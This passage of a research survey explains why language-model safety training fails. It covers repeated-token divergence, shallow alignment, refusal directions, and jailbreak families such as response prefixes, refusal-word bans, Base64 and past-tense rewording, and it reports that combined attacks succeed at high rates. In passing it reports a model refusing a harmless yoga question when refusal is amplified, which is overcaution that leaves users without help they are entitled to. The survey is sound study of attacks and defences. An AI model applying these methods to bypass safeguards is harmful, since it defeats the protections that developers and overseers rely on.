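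Later work supports the central idea. Kiya and colleagues forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as a first token must. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads for which this token was a sink rose from 0.1 to 74 per cent. They also gave the model runs of identical tokens with one different token near the beginning. The tokens before the different one had enlarged hidden states, but the effect faded after it. This fits the finding that asking for multi-token words rarely causes divergence.

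The results were less consistent in two of the five models that Kiya and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Pythia 1B. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral had less use for a position-based sink in training because it reads long texts through a sliding window that eventually leaves the first token behind. Its sink depends on the BOS token itself. When they removed that token, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 87 to 2 per cent in Mistral, compared with 94 to 89 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Yona and colleagues warn that the behaviour they found in the first attention layer was unique to Llama 2. The details vary between models, even if an unmixed attention output is a common trigger.

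False sinks could do harm because attention that would normally go to one empty token spreads across hundreds of them. Peng and colleagues measured a mild form of this by adding extra BOS tokens to the start of short texts. With eight BOS tokens instead of one, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on the rest of the text rose from about 14 to about 19, a noticeable loss of accuracy but far from a breakdown.

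Some failures with repeated tokens have causes other than attention sinks. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined why five small Llama and Qwen models miscount identical words in a list. The models spread their attention over the list almost exactly as they did in a comparable task that they got right, which ruled out sinks as the explanation.

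### From divergence to recited text

The sink account explains how a long run of repeated words might disrupt a model, but not why the model would then recite its training data, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of a leak is also weak. After 50 repeats of one word, Pythia 12B wrote a few sentences about 3D printing that resemble a web page in its training data. The two passages share only a topic and a few phrases, which any competent model might produce, and the output would not count as recitation under the usual 50-token test.

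Not every repeated token creates a sink. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create one, although the theorem applies to every token. The runs may have been too short, or a sink may also require some other failure. Such differences between tokens could partly explain why ChatGPT output much more training data when repeating "company" than when repeating "know", but no one has looked for sinks in that model.

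Results from base models are the best evidence that divergence can occur without any failure of fine-tuning. The 12 open models that diverged in the later tests by Nasr and colleagues were all base models, which had not been fine-tuned for chat. Divergence rates were 32.3 per cent for OPT 1.3B and 85.3 per cent for Pythia 1.4B. The two models are about the same size, so size does not explain the difference.

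The same tests also show that divergence is not enough to make a model recite memorised text, since these models hardly ever did. Google's newer chat models also diverged often but rarely recited. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports 3,750 attempts using 125 single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59 per cent of the time and the smaller Gemini 2.0 models about 69 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only about 0.2 per cent of the text they produced after diverging was memorised, down from 0.35 per cent.

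### Whether a diverged chat model is back in its base state

Nasr and colleagues described the diverged ChatGPT as behaving like a base model. The text it recited does seem to come from pretraining. They took the 1,000 longest recited strings and gave all but the last 50 tokens of each to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that had probably been fine-tuned on different data. It completed 75 per cent of them. Ko and colleagues observed that entropy rises before recited text, which also fits a return to the start of a document, since a document can open in many ways.

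ChatGPT recited training data about three times as often after diverging as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did under ordinary prompting. This seems to count against the idea that divergence only undoes the chat training, because in that case the two rates should be similar.

The comparison is too rough to be conclusive. The sister model is fine-tuned, so its rate may differ from that of the base model, which OpenAI has not released. It was also given different prompts, which were snippets of Wikipedia to continue. The threefold figure uses its rate of 0.85 per cent, but the 2025 paper also reports a rate of 2.48 per cent for the same model in a smaller test with 1,000 snippets, which is close to the diverged ChatGPT's rate of nearly 3 per cent.

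The convergence theorem compares a model with itself, which suggests instead that a diverged chat model comes to resemble the same chat model given a single word and no template. Its fine-tuned weights are unchanged, but the markers that normally trigger its chat behaviour no longer affect its output. This would explain why the repeated word affected the subject of the text that followed. If the model processes "poem" as the first word of a document, it might well go on to produce a poem, whereas a complete reset would have erased the word too.

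But most of what ChatGPT wrote after diverging was nonsense, whereas a normally functioning base model can usually write something readable from one opening word. The false attention sinks may keep disrupting the model after it stops repeating. A diverged chat model therefore probably behaves like neither its base model nor a normal chat model. Researchers could test this on open models by measuring the KL divergence between the diverged model's next-token predictions and those of both the base model and the chat model run without its template.

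### Recitation without repetition

The attention account explains why the repeated-word attack is sensitive to tokenisation, why divergence begins suddenly after a few hundred repeats, and why base models diverge too. Some newer models allow a stricter test because they have gated attention, which lets a head output nothing and so removes the need for a sink. If these models still diverge on long runs, false sinks cannot be the general cause.

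A model can also recite training data when the prompt contains no repetition. Ko and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would keep a model's predictions as uncertain as possible. These strings made Llama 2 70B recite training data in up to 22.2 per cent of runs, compared with 0.2 per cent for repetition prompts. The strings might also create sinks, but some other kind of confusion could cause the recitation. Nasr and colleagues got gpt-3.5-turbo to recite without a confusing prompt by fine-tuning it to complete passages of text.

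The attention account explains even less well why models recite text when simply asked to. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 recited thousands of words of *Harry Potter* without losing their place, which a model that had lost track of its context could not have done. The account also fails to explain most successful jailbreaks, because a model has to understand a forbidden request to answer it usefully.

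## The view that safety behaviour is concentrated in a few places

A jailbroken model can usually still understand the request, so the jailbreak must disable something much narrower than the model's ability to use its context. One explanation is that safety fine-tuning changes a model in only a few places, so an attack that bypasses them bypasses most of the safety behaviour. Researchers have looked for these places in the opening words of a reply, in the network's internal directions and components, and in the chat template.

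### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow if fine-tuning changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of its reply. They measured this with the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. If the chat model gives the next token $v$ a probability of $P(v)$ and the base model gives it $Q(v)$, the divergence is

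$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v \in V} P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose that a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.9 in the chat model and 0.01 in the base model. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 4.05 - 0.23 = 3.82.$$

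Later in the reply, the chat model might give a word a probability of 0.90 where the base model gives it 0.88. The same sum then comes to about 0.002, nearly 2,000 times smaller.

Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. They then gave these answers to the base and chat versions of each model and measured how much the two versions' predictions diverged at every token. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, where the chat models predicted the next words much as the base models did. If safety fine-tuning had changed the whole reply, the chat models would have kept diverging from the base models, for example by predicting a switch to a refusal.

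Part of this fall may have nothing to do with safety. Text becomes more predictable as it goes on, and Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models also converge during ordinary answers. Changing the opening words and observing what follows provides more convincing evidence.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1 per cent of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7 per cent of its replies with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with openings like these. The table shows the share of replies that were harmful.

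| Opening placed in the base model's reply | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat models gave harmful replies 0 and 2.1 per cent of the time with no opening supplied. A five-word refusal opening made the base models almost as safe, because they had learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing. Safety fine-tuning could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making such an opening likely.

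Conversely, when the chat models' replies already contained the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as that start got longer. This helps explain why several other attacks work. Some prompts make an agreeable opening more probable, and drawing many random replies may produce one that does not open with a refusal. Further fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B's share of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six parameter updates, and changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens.

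### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example replies do not start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a half-finished harmful answer for the reward model to penalise.

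Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it is already going. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of replies if, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a position after which it gives every actual next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$.

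Training hardly changes a prediction that is already nearly certain. If the correct next token has probability $p$, a training step pushes up that token's internal score in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose a training example contains the refusal "I cannot help with that request." The base model might give "I" a probability of 0.01 as the first word and "that" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot help with". The push on "I" is then about 50 times as strong as the push on "that".

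Lyu and colleagues prove that, under this property, the sensitivity of late predictions to the model's parameters is at most

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the scores. They also prove that, if the training steps are small enough, the late predictions stay close to those of the base model throughout supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization.

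Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. The researchers measured the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the limit is high enough to hold for any prediction, so the theorem places no constraint on these models. The mechanism could still operate in a weaker form, in which the push on a later token would be, on average, about half as strong as on a token to which the model had assigned almost no probability.

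*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive training signals from many positions. This would apply to fine-tuning on any text, whereas the consistency explanation implies that the concentration depends on how predictable the rest of the reply is. Both effects could contribute.

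If consistency is the cause, the start of a reply matters only because that is where the model normally begins either to refuse or to answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this with replies that began as refusals and turned harmful partway through. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B continued the harmful text more than 75 per cent of the time. Starting with a refusal evidently gives little protection once the reply has turned harmful.

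Training can also change where safety behaviour is concentrated. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that, before replying, writes an assessment of the conversation and then a token that records its decision. The divergence between this model and its counterpart without the safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. The concentration in the first few tokens therefore results from how developers have usually trained refusals.

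### Safety tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, asked which words carry the change. They had the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B answer harmful requests, and compared the probabilities that the chat and base versions gave every token in the vocabulary at each step. The score of a token $v$ is its average gain:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

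Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the reply before step $t$. The researchers call the 50 tokens with the highest scores safety tokens. The top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". None of these is about safety, but together they make up much of a typical refusal.

Wang and colleagues also raised the scores of all 50 safety tokens at every step, which multiplied their odds against any other token by about 150. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. When the researchers raised the scores of 50 random tokens instead, the share was 35 per cent. When they blocked the safety tokens, it rose only to 41.5 per cent.

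So making these tokens likely is enough to prevent harmful answers, but the model can mostly avoid harmful answers without them. Even the first finding is uncertain, because a model that keeps producing "I", "cannot" and "but" may be writing nonsense, which a judge would also count as harmless. Wang and colleagues also appear to have run the test on the base model. If so, the blocking result is weak evidence of what safety fine-tuning added.

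### A direction for refusal

One can treat the few thousand numbers in a hidden state as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. They took the average hidden state over 128 harmful requests, $H$, and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones, $S$:

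$$r = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and each template token after the request. The researchers chose the candidate that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identified a direction in the hidden states linked to refusal in all 13 open chat models it tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

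The models otherwise worked much as before. With the direction removed, Llama 3 70B's score on school maths problems fell only from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent. But scores on a test of truthfulness fell in every model family, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a chat model might normally be guarded about.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9 per cent of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 4.4 per cent with its default one. Qwen 72B complied with 79.2 per cent without a system prompt and 78.0 per cent with its default one. Llama 2 70B's refusals must therefore have depended on something else as well, which the system prompt could activate.

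Arditi and colleagues also found that a prompt-based attack can weaken the refusal direction. When they added a particular string of characters after a harmful request, Qwen 1.8B did not refuse, and the direction was about as weak in its hidden states as it was for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. This is good evidence that a prompt can act on the same signal as the direct intervention, although it comes from one string and one small model.

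*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same method to extract a refusal direction from two newer models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averages. Their program adjusted a direction until removing it made a model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and neither the model's other behaviour nor its harmless answers changed much. They then extended the search to sets of directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ at right angles to one another, such that every combination

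$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

Two directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one could weaken the other in later layers, so they looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusals more effectively than removing the direction found by averaging.

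This counts against a single direction, but it is unclear how many separate mechanisms there are. The researchers used the original direction to generate one set of target replies for all the searches, so the results may be several ways of producing one effect. An optimiser might also find directions that the model never normally uses. The researchers partly answered that concern by showing that optimised prompts could suppress one of the new directions.

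In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to zero for two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, so the directions for different categories were similar but not identical.

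Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording. One led to remarks about not being human, and another to brief expressions of confusion. In the main results, the researchers added the directions so strongly that the models refused almost every harmless request too, which would make differences between directions hard to see. However, adding them less strongly produced roughly the same pattern.

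Removing directions was more informative. Removing a direction calculated from a single category stopped between 0 and 73.5 per cent of refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing one calculated from all the categories together stopped 69.5 to 87.1 per cent, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. But some of their results are hard to reconcile. They report that removing the main safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, yet in Gemma 2 9B it stopped only 1.8 per cent of refusals in the mixed set.

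To look for the core, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features out of many possible ones. Some features were active in every category, while many others were specific to a subject or a style of refusal. Directions that mix the same core features in different proportions would differ but still have similar effects.

### Recognising harm without refusing

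Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, published in 2025, reports that models represent the two separately. Hidden states at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the template that follows it clustered by whether the model refused. A harmful request that the model accepted therefore clustered with other harmful requests at one token and with other accepted requests a few tokens later.

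To separate the causal effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers followed each harmless request with a question asking the model whether the request could cause harm, to which it had to answer "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

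The second result is ambiguous, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. "No" was the correct answer, but the researchers also counted it as a refusal token, so a direction that only promotes negative words would have produced it however the model judged the request. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words directly. The result for the harmfulness direction does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the two signals differ.

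If the signals for harmfulness and refusal differ, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The researchers found this pattern for some jailbreaks. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75 per cent of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built to detect harmful content. But *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the reply begins, so the pattern probably varies with the attack.

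### Neurons, weights and layers

Other researchers have tried to trace safety behaviour to particular parts of the network. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified a set of "safety neurons". A classifier using the activity of 1,500 of them at the end of a prompt predicted with 79.4 per cent accuracy on new benchmarks whether the reply would be harmful. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes findings that only certain layers are essential to a model's defences. Developers could apply such results by freezing the relevant parts during later fine-tuning.

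Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three requirements for a genuine safety region. Changing it should change the model's safety behaviour, it should leave other abilities alone, and different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same region. Earlier work had mostly checked only the first two. To test the third, they applied four published methods to ten sets of prompts each and measured the overlap between the resulting regions $S_1, \dots, S_{10}$:

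$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}$$

For the methods that select individual weights or neurons, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 when the researchers left out parts that also mattered for harmless requests. A method that selects parts of a small add-on set of weights had an overlap of 0.39 on one model and 0.01 on another. The researchers could not reproduce the results of the fourth method, which looks for safety layers, on any of four models.

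The overlap scores may overstate the disagreement, because a part counts as shared only if all ten regions contain it. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 are unique to that region. The overlap is then 80 out of 280 distinct weights, or 0.29, even though any two regions share 80 per cent of their weights. The low scores therefore do not rule out a stable core. Li and colleagues leave open whether no well-defined region exists or the methods are too crude to find it. In either case, a developer would still have difficulty knowing which weights to freeze.

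### Dependence on the chat template

Refusals also depend on the template tokens, the markers around the user's words. The researchers who separated harmfulness from refusal noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in a range of chat models. They argue that these models base their safety decisions too heavily on information gathered at the template tokens, which makes the decisions easier to disrupt.

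In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted that marker, which normally opens the assistant's turn, into replies that already contained a long stretch of harmful text. Most models would otherwise have continued the text, but many refused once the marker was repeated. One likely reason is that safety fine-tuning had taught them to refuse immediately after this marker. The harmful text already in the reply may also have made the request easier to recognise as harmful than it would have been from a disguised prompt alone.

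The hidden states were consistent with this. Linear probes on the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5 per cent accuracy. Probes on the last word of the reply did consistently worse, and in Llama 3.1 8B the states at that word became harder to separate as the reply went on. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs often failed to refuse even with the marker, although a probe on its hidden states could still identify the harmful conversations almost perfectly.

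These results complicate the description of safety fine-tuning as "shallow". Qi and colleagues found that chat and base models predict nearly the same words late in a harmful answer. But the chat model may still contain a signal that the answer is harmful, even if fine-tuning has little effect on its output at that point.

### What disabling a behaviour reveals about its location

Removing a direction can show that refusals depend on it under the conditions of the test, and adding it can show that it is enough to cause them. Neither result shows where the model distinguishes a dangerous request from a harmless one. Similarly, cutting the wire between a smoke alarm's detector and its siren silences the alarm, and sending a current through the wire sounds the siren without any smoke, but the wire does not detect smoke.

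Comparisons with random tokens, strings and directions can rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. They can't rule out that the place where researchers intervened is only one step in a longer process, and the variety of successful interventions suggests that it often is. Changing the opening words, removing a direction and leaving out template tokens can each stop a refusal, probably by acting on different stages of the same process. The model gathers information about the request at the template tokens, a refusal signal forms there, the signal makes a refusing first word likely, and the rest of the refusal follows from that word. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the hidden states at the template tokens, which fits this account.

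The refusal direction meets Li and colleagues' requirements reasonably well. Removing it has a large effect on safety and a small one on most other abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised directions reduced the damage to truthfulness by 40 per cent on average, so some of the damage came from imprecise extraction. The direction does worst on the third requirement, because different kinds of refusal give different directions. Llama 2 also still refused most requests after the direction was removed when it had a system prompt, which shows that a signal can be essential in one setting and largely replaceable in another.

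The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the view, that refusals in these models depend on a few places and that an attacker who controls one of them can usually prevent a refusal. It gives weaker support to the claim that safety fine-tuning changed nothing else. According to Joad and colleagues, earlier work found that base models already refuse some requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Pretraining may have produced part of what researchers find in these places, and fine-tuning may have strengthened it.

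### From small open models to frontier models

The claim that the opening words matter is the best supported in larger and newer systems, because researchers can test it without access to hidden states. Zhang and colleagues report that 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from nearly 100 to below 10 per cent in several models, including gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from the same year, continued to refuse after more tokens, but its refusal rate was below 25 per cent after 100. With the assistant marker inserted, it refused more than 95 per cent of the time even after 500 tokens. Refusal in this frontier model therefore depended at least on position and on the template.

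Claims about internal directions are harder to extend to other models. Outsiders cannot examine the hidden states of most commercial models, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for these or for larger models. Joad and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about those above 70 billion. The trend in the Qwen 2.5 family suggests that a single direction becomes a less complete description as models grow, but the largest Qwen 2.5 model compared had only 14 billion parameters.

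Models that reason before answering may also make their safety decisions elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* shows that training can move the critical point into a written assessment, and a long chain of reasoning could have the same effect without anyone planning it. However, gpt-oss writes out its reasoning, and that alone did not protect it. Where newer models make these decisions will depend on whether their developers trained them to reconsider a reply after starting it.

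## The view that attacks exploit conflicting aims and gaps in safety training

On this view, whether a prompt gets past a model's refusals depends on what the developer rewarded in training and on which kinds of prompt the safety training covered. The location of safety behaviour in the network is secondary, since a developer could know exactly which parts of the model produce refusals and still be unable to say which prompts will get past them.

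*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the two ideas central to this view. The first is competing objectives, where following instructions and continuing text naturally can pull a model towards an answer that its safety training should prevent. The second is mismatched generalisation, where pretraining covers many kinds of input that safety training does not, so a model can understand a request that it has never learned to refuse.

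### Competing objectives

In ordinary use, a model can follow instructions, write natural text and refuse harmful requests without conflict. An attacker makes these aims conflict by writing a prompt that the model cannot refuse without disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text unnaturally.

Wei and colleagues tested two such attacks on GPT-4 in 2023, using 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. One attack required the reply to open with cheerful agreement. GPT-4 complied with seven of the requests, compared with one when the researchers sent them unaltered. When the required opening was "Hello!" instead, it complied with two. The other attack forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 complied with eight requests. It complied with none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies. The numbers are small, but the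 controls make it unlikely that adding any instruction at all would have had the same effect.

The researchers trace the conflict to the way developers train chat models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI maximised a sum of three terms, which in simplified form is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for its reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $z$ is text from the pretraining data. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for departing from its earlier predictions, and the third, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety competes with pretraining even during safety training, and that a larger model trained in the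 same way would have the same problem.

The formula does not show how much this competition matters. Harmful requests are a small share of all prompts, so a model could refuse every one of them while barely worsening the second and third terms. The competition within $r$ may be more serious, because the reward model has to favour helpful answers to most requests and refusals of a few, and a well-disguised harmful request looks like a harmless one.

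### Mismatched generalisation

Let $P$ be the kinds of input that a model can handle, and $S$ the kinds on which its safety training works. The inputs open to attack are those in $P$ but not in $S$:

$$V = P \setminus S.$$

This is the simplest form of the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining covers almost every kind of text, while safety examples are mostly plain requests in widely used languages. The gap doesn't require conflicting objectives or a faulty component. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the idea by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

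Wei and colleagues illustrated the gap with Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34 per cent of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 with 38 per cent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3 per cent, because it usually could not interpret the request. $P$ grows as models improve, so the researchers warned that scaling would add vulnerabilities unless developers also enlarged $S$.

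An ordinary change of wording can be enough to get past safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1 per cent of the direct requests. When given up to 20 past-tense versions of each, it complied with 88 per cent according to one automated judge and 65 per cent according to another. Future-tense versions worked less well, at 61 per cent according to the first judge. GPT-4o had certainly seen the past tense in fine-tuning, but perhaps rarely in requests it should refuse, since most questions about history are harmless.

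Models show the same weakness in languages with little training text. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into such languages succeeded 79 per cent of the time against GPT-4. According to research cited in *LSR* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of training text but by only 20 per cent in those with little.

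*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that hidden states in low-resource languages already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but that the distinction often fails to produce a refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in these languages are only weakly connected to the representations of harm that models learn from English, though its evidence is correlational. The two findings are compatible if the model represents the harm in a form that its refusal mechanism, trained mainly on English, barely responds to. In that case, the gap in the training data explains which languages fail, and the failure occurs between representing the harm and refusing.

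### The main families of jailbreak

Role-play attacks exploit a model's training to stay in whatever character the user assigns, including one who would never refuse. Prompts with many examples of harmful answers exploit its tendency to continue a pattern. Both are mainly cases of competing objectives. Attacks that use unusual languages and encodings are cases of mismatched generalisation, because the model can read such text but its safety training hardly covered it.

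Response prefixes exploit a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. They exploit both conflicting aims and gaps in safety training, because a natural continuation competes with a refusal and safety training has seldom covered replies that someone else began.

Many attacks combine several of these properties. Wei and colleagues found that the required opening, the ban on refusal wording and Base64 each succeeded with 22 to 34 per cent of requests when used alone on GPT-4. All three together succeeded with 56 per cent, and a version with further constraints on style and format reached 94 per cent.

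Some attacks don't fit well under either conflicting aims or gaps in safety training. Automated searches can produce near-nonsense strings that prevent a refusal, and these strings are as unlike the pretraining data as they are unlike the safety training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that different attack methods on Gemma 7B exploited distinct features of prompts, so two categories may be too few.

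Another risk is that this view can explain any successful attack after the fact, because it is easy to find an objective that the attack set against safety or a kind of input that the safety data lacked. Wei and colleagues partly avoided this by using the two ideas to design new attacks, which did better than existing ones. They then tested the best ones on 317 requests they had not seen while designing them, and the success rates were similar.

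### Conflicts between norms

The philosopher Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that competing objectives reveal an ability that models lack. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but sometimes no reply can satisfy all three norms. For example, a student preparing for a debate might ask for the best case for a hateful position. A helpful reply could do harm, even if the student is real and sincere.

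Philosophers since W. D. Ross have distinguished a duty that counts in favour of an action from what one ought to do all things considered. For example, someone should break a promise to meet a friend in order to prevent a serious accident. People can usually weigh two such duties in context, but they can also fail to, as when a caller with an urgent deadline talks an employee into giving away a password. An employee who is not under too much pressure can stop and ask what might happen, what the rules say and whether there is another way to help.

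According to Millière, preference training only strengthens a model's dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt. When a prompt triggers two conflicting dispositions, the model follows the stronger one, and an attacker can choose wording that makes the disposition to be helpful the stronger. Developers can train against each attack as it appears, but the next one will use different wording.

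One could object that models merely fail to notice how absurd some of the attackers' stories are. Millière replies that other successful stories are quite plausible, and that a model can recognise an absurd one when asked directly. This answers the objection well, but it does not prove that models lack the capacity to weigh norms. A model might have the capacity and fail to use it, as the employee on the phone did.

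The comparison with people is also imperfect. An employee who heard a twentieth version of the same request would be suspicious, but a chat model usually receives each attempt in a new conversation, with no record of the earlier ones.

### Models that reason before they answer

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are the natural test of Millière's argument, since they at least appear to deliberate. He tried several attacks on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. In some cases its reasoning included a safety concern, but its answer was still harmful. In another, the model refused, but its visible reasoning already contained the dangerous information. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found something similar in OpenAI's o1-preview, which complied with 78 per cent of requests in the past tense, although many of the answers were less specific than an attacker would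 want. Summaries of its reasoning mentioned possible harm and then treated the question as history.

These are early models, and Millière's evidence is a handful of conversations. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues made a much larger comparison, testing 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts that included 56 known jailbreak techniques. They also added text that imitated the start of a chain of reasoning that complies with the request, either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the reply. They ranked the models by averaging each model's worst results on five test sets, one result per set.

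The most resistant models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, all of which reason before answering. The weakest families were Mistral v0.3, Seed-OSS and a group of models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. As Wei and colleagues had expected, larger models were not generally safer. Within most families, they were more vulnerable.

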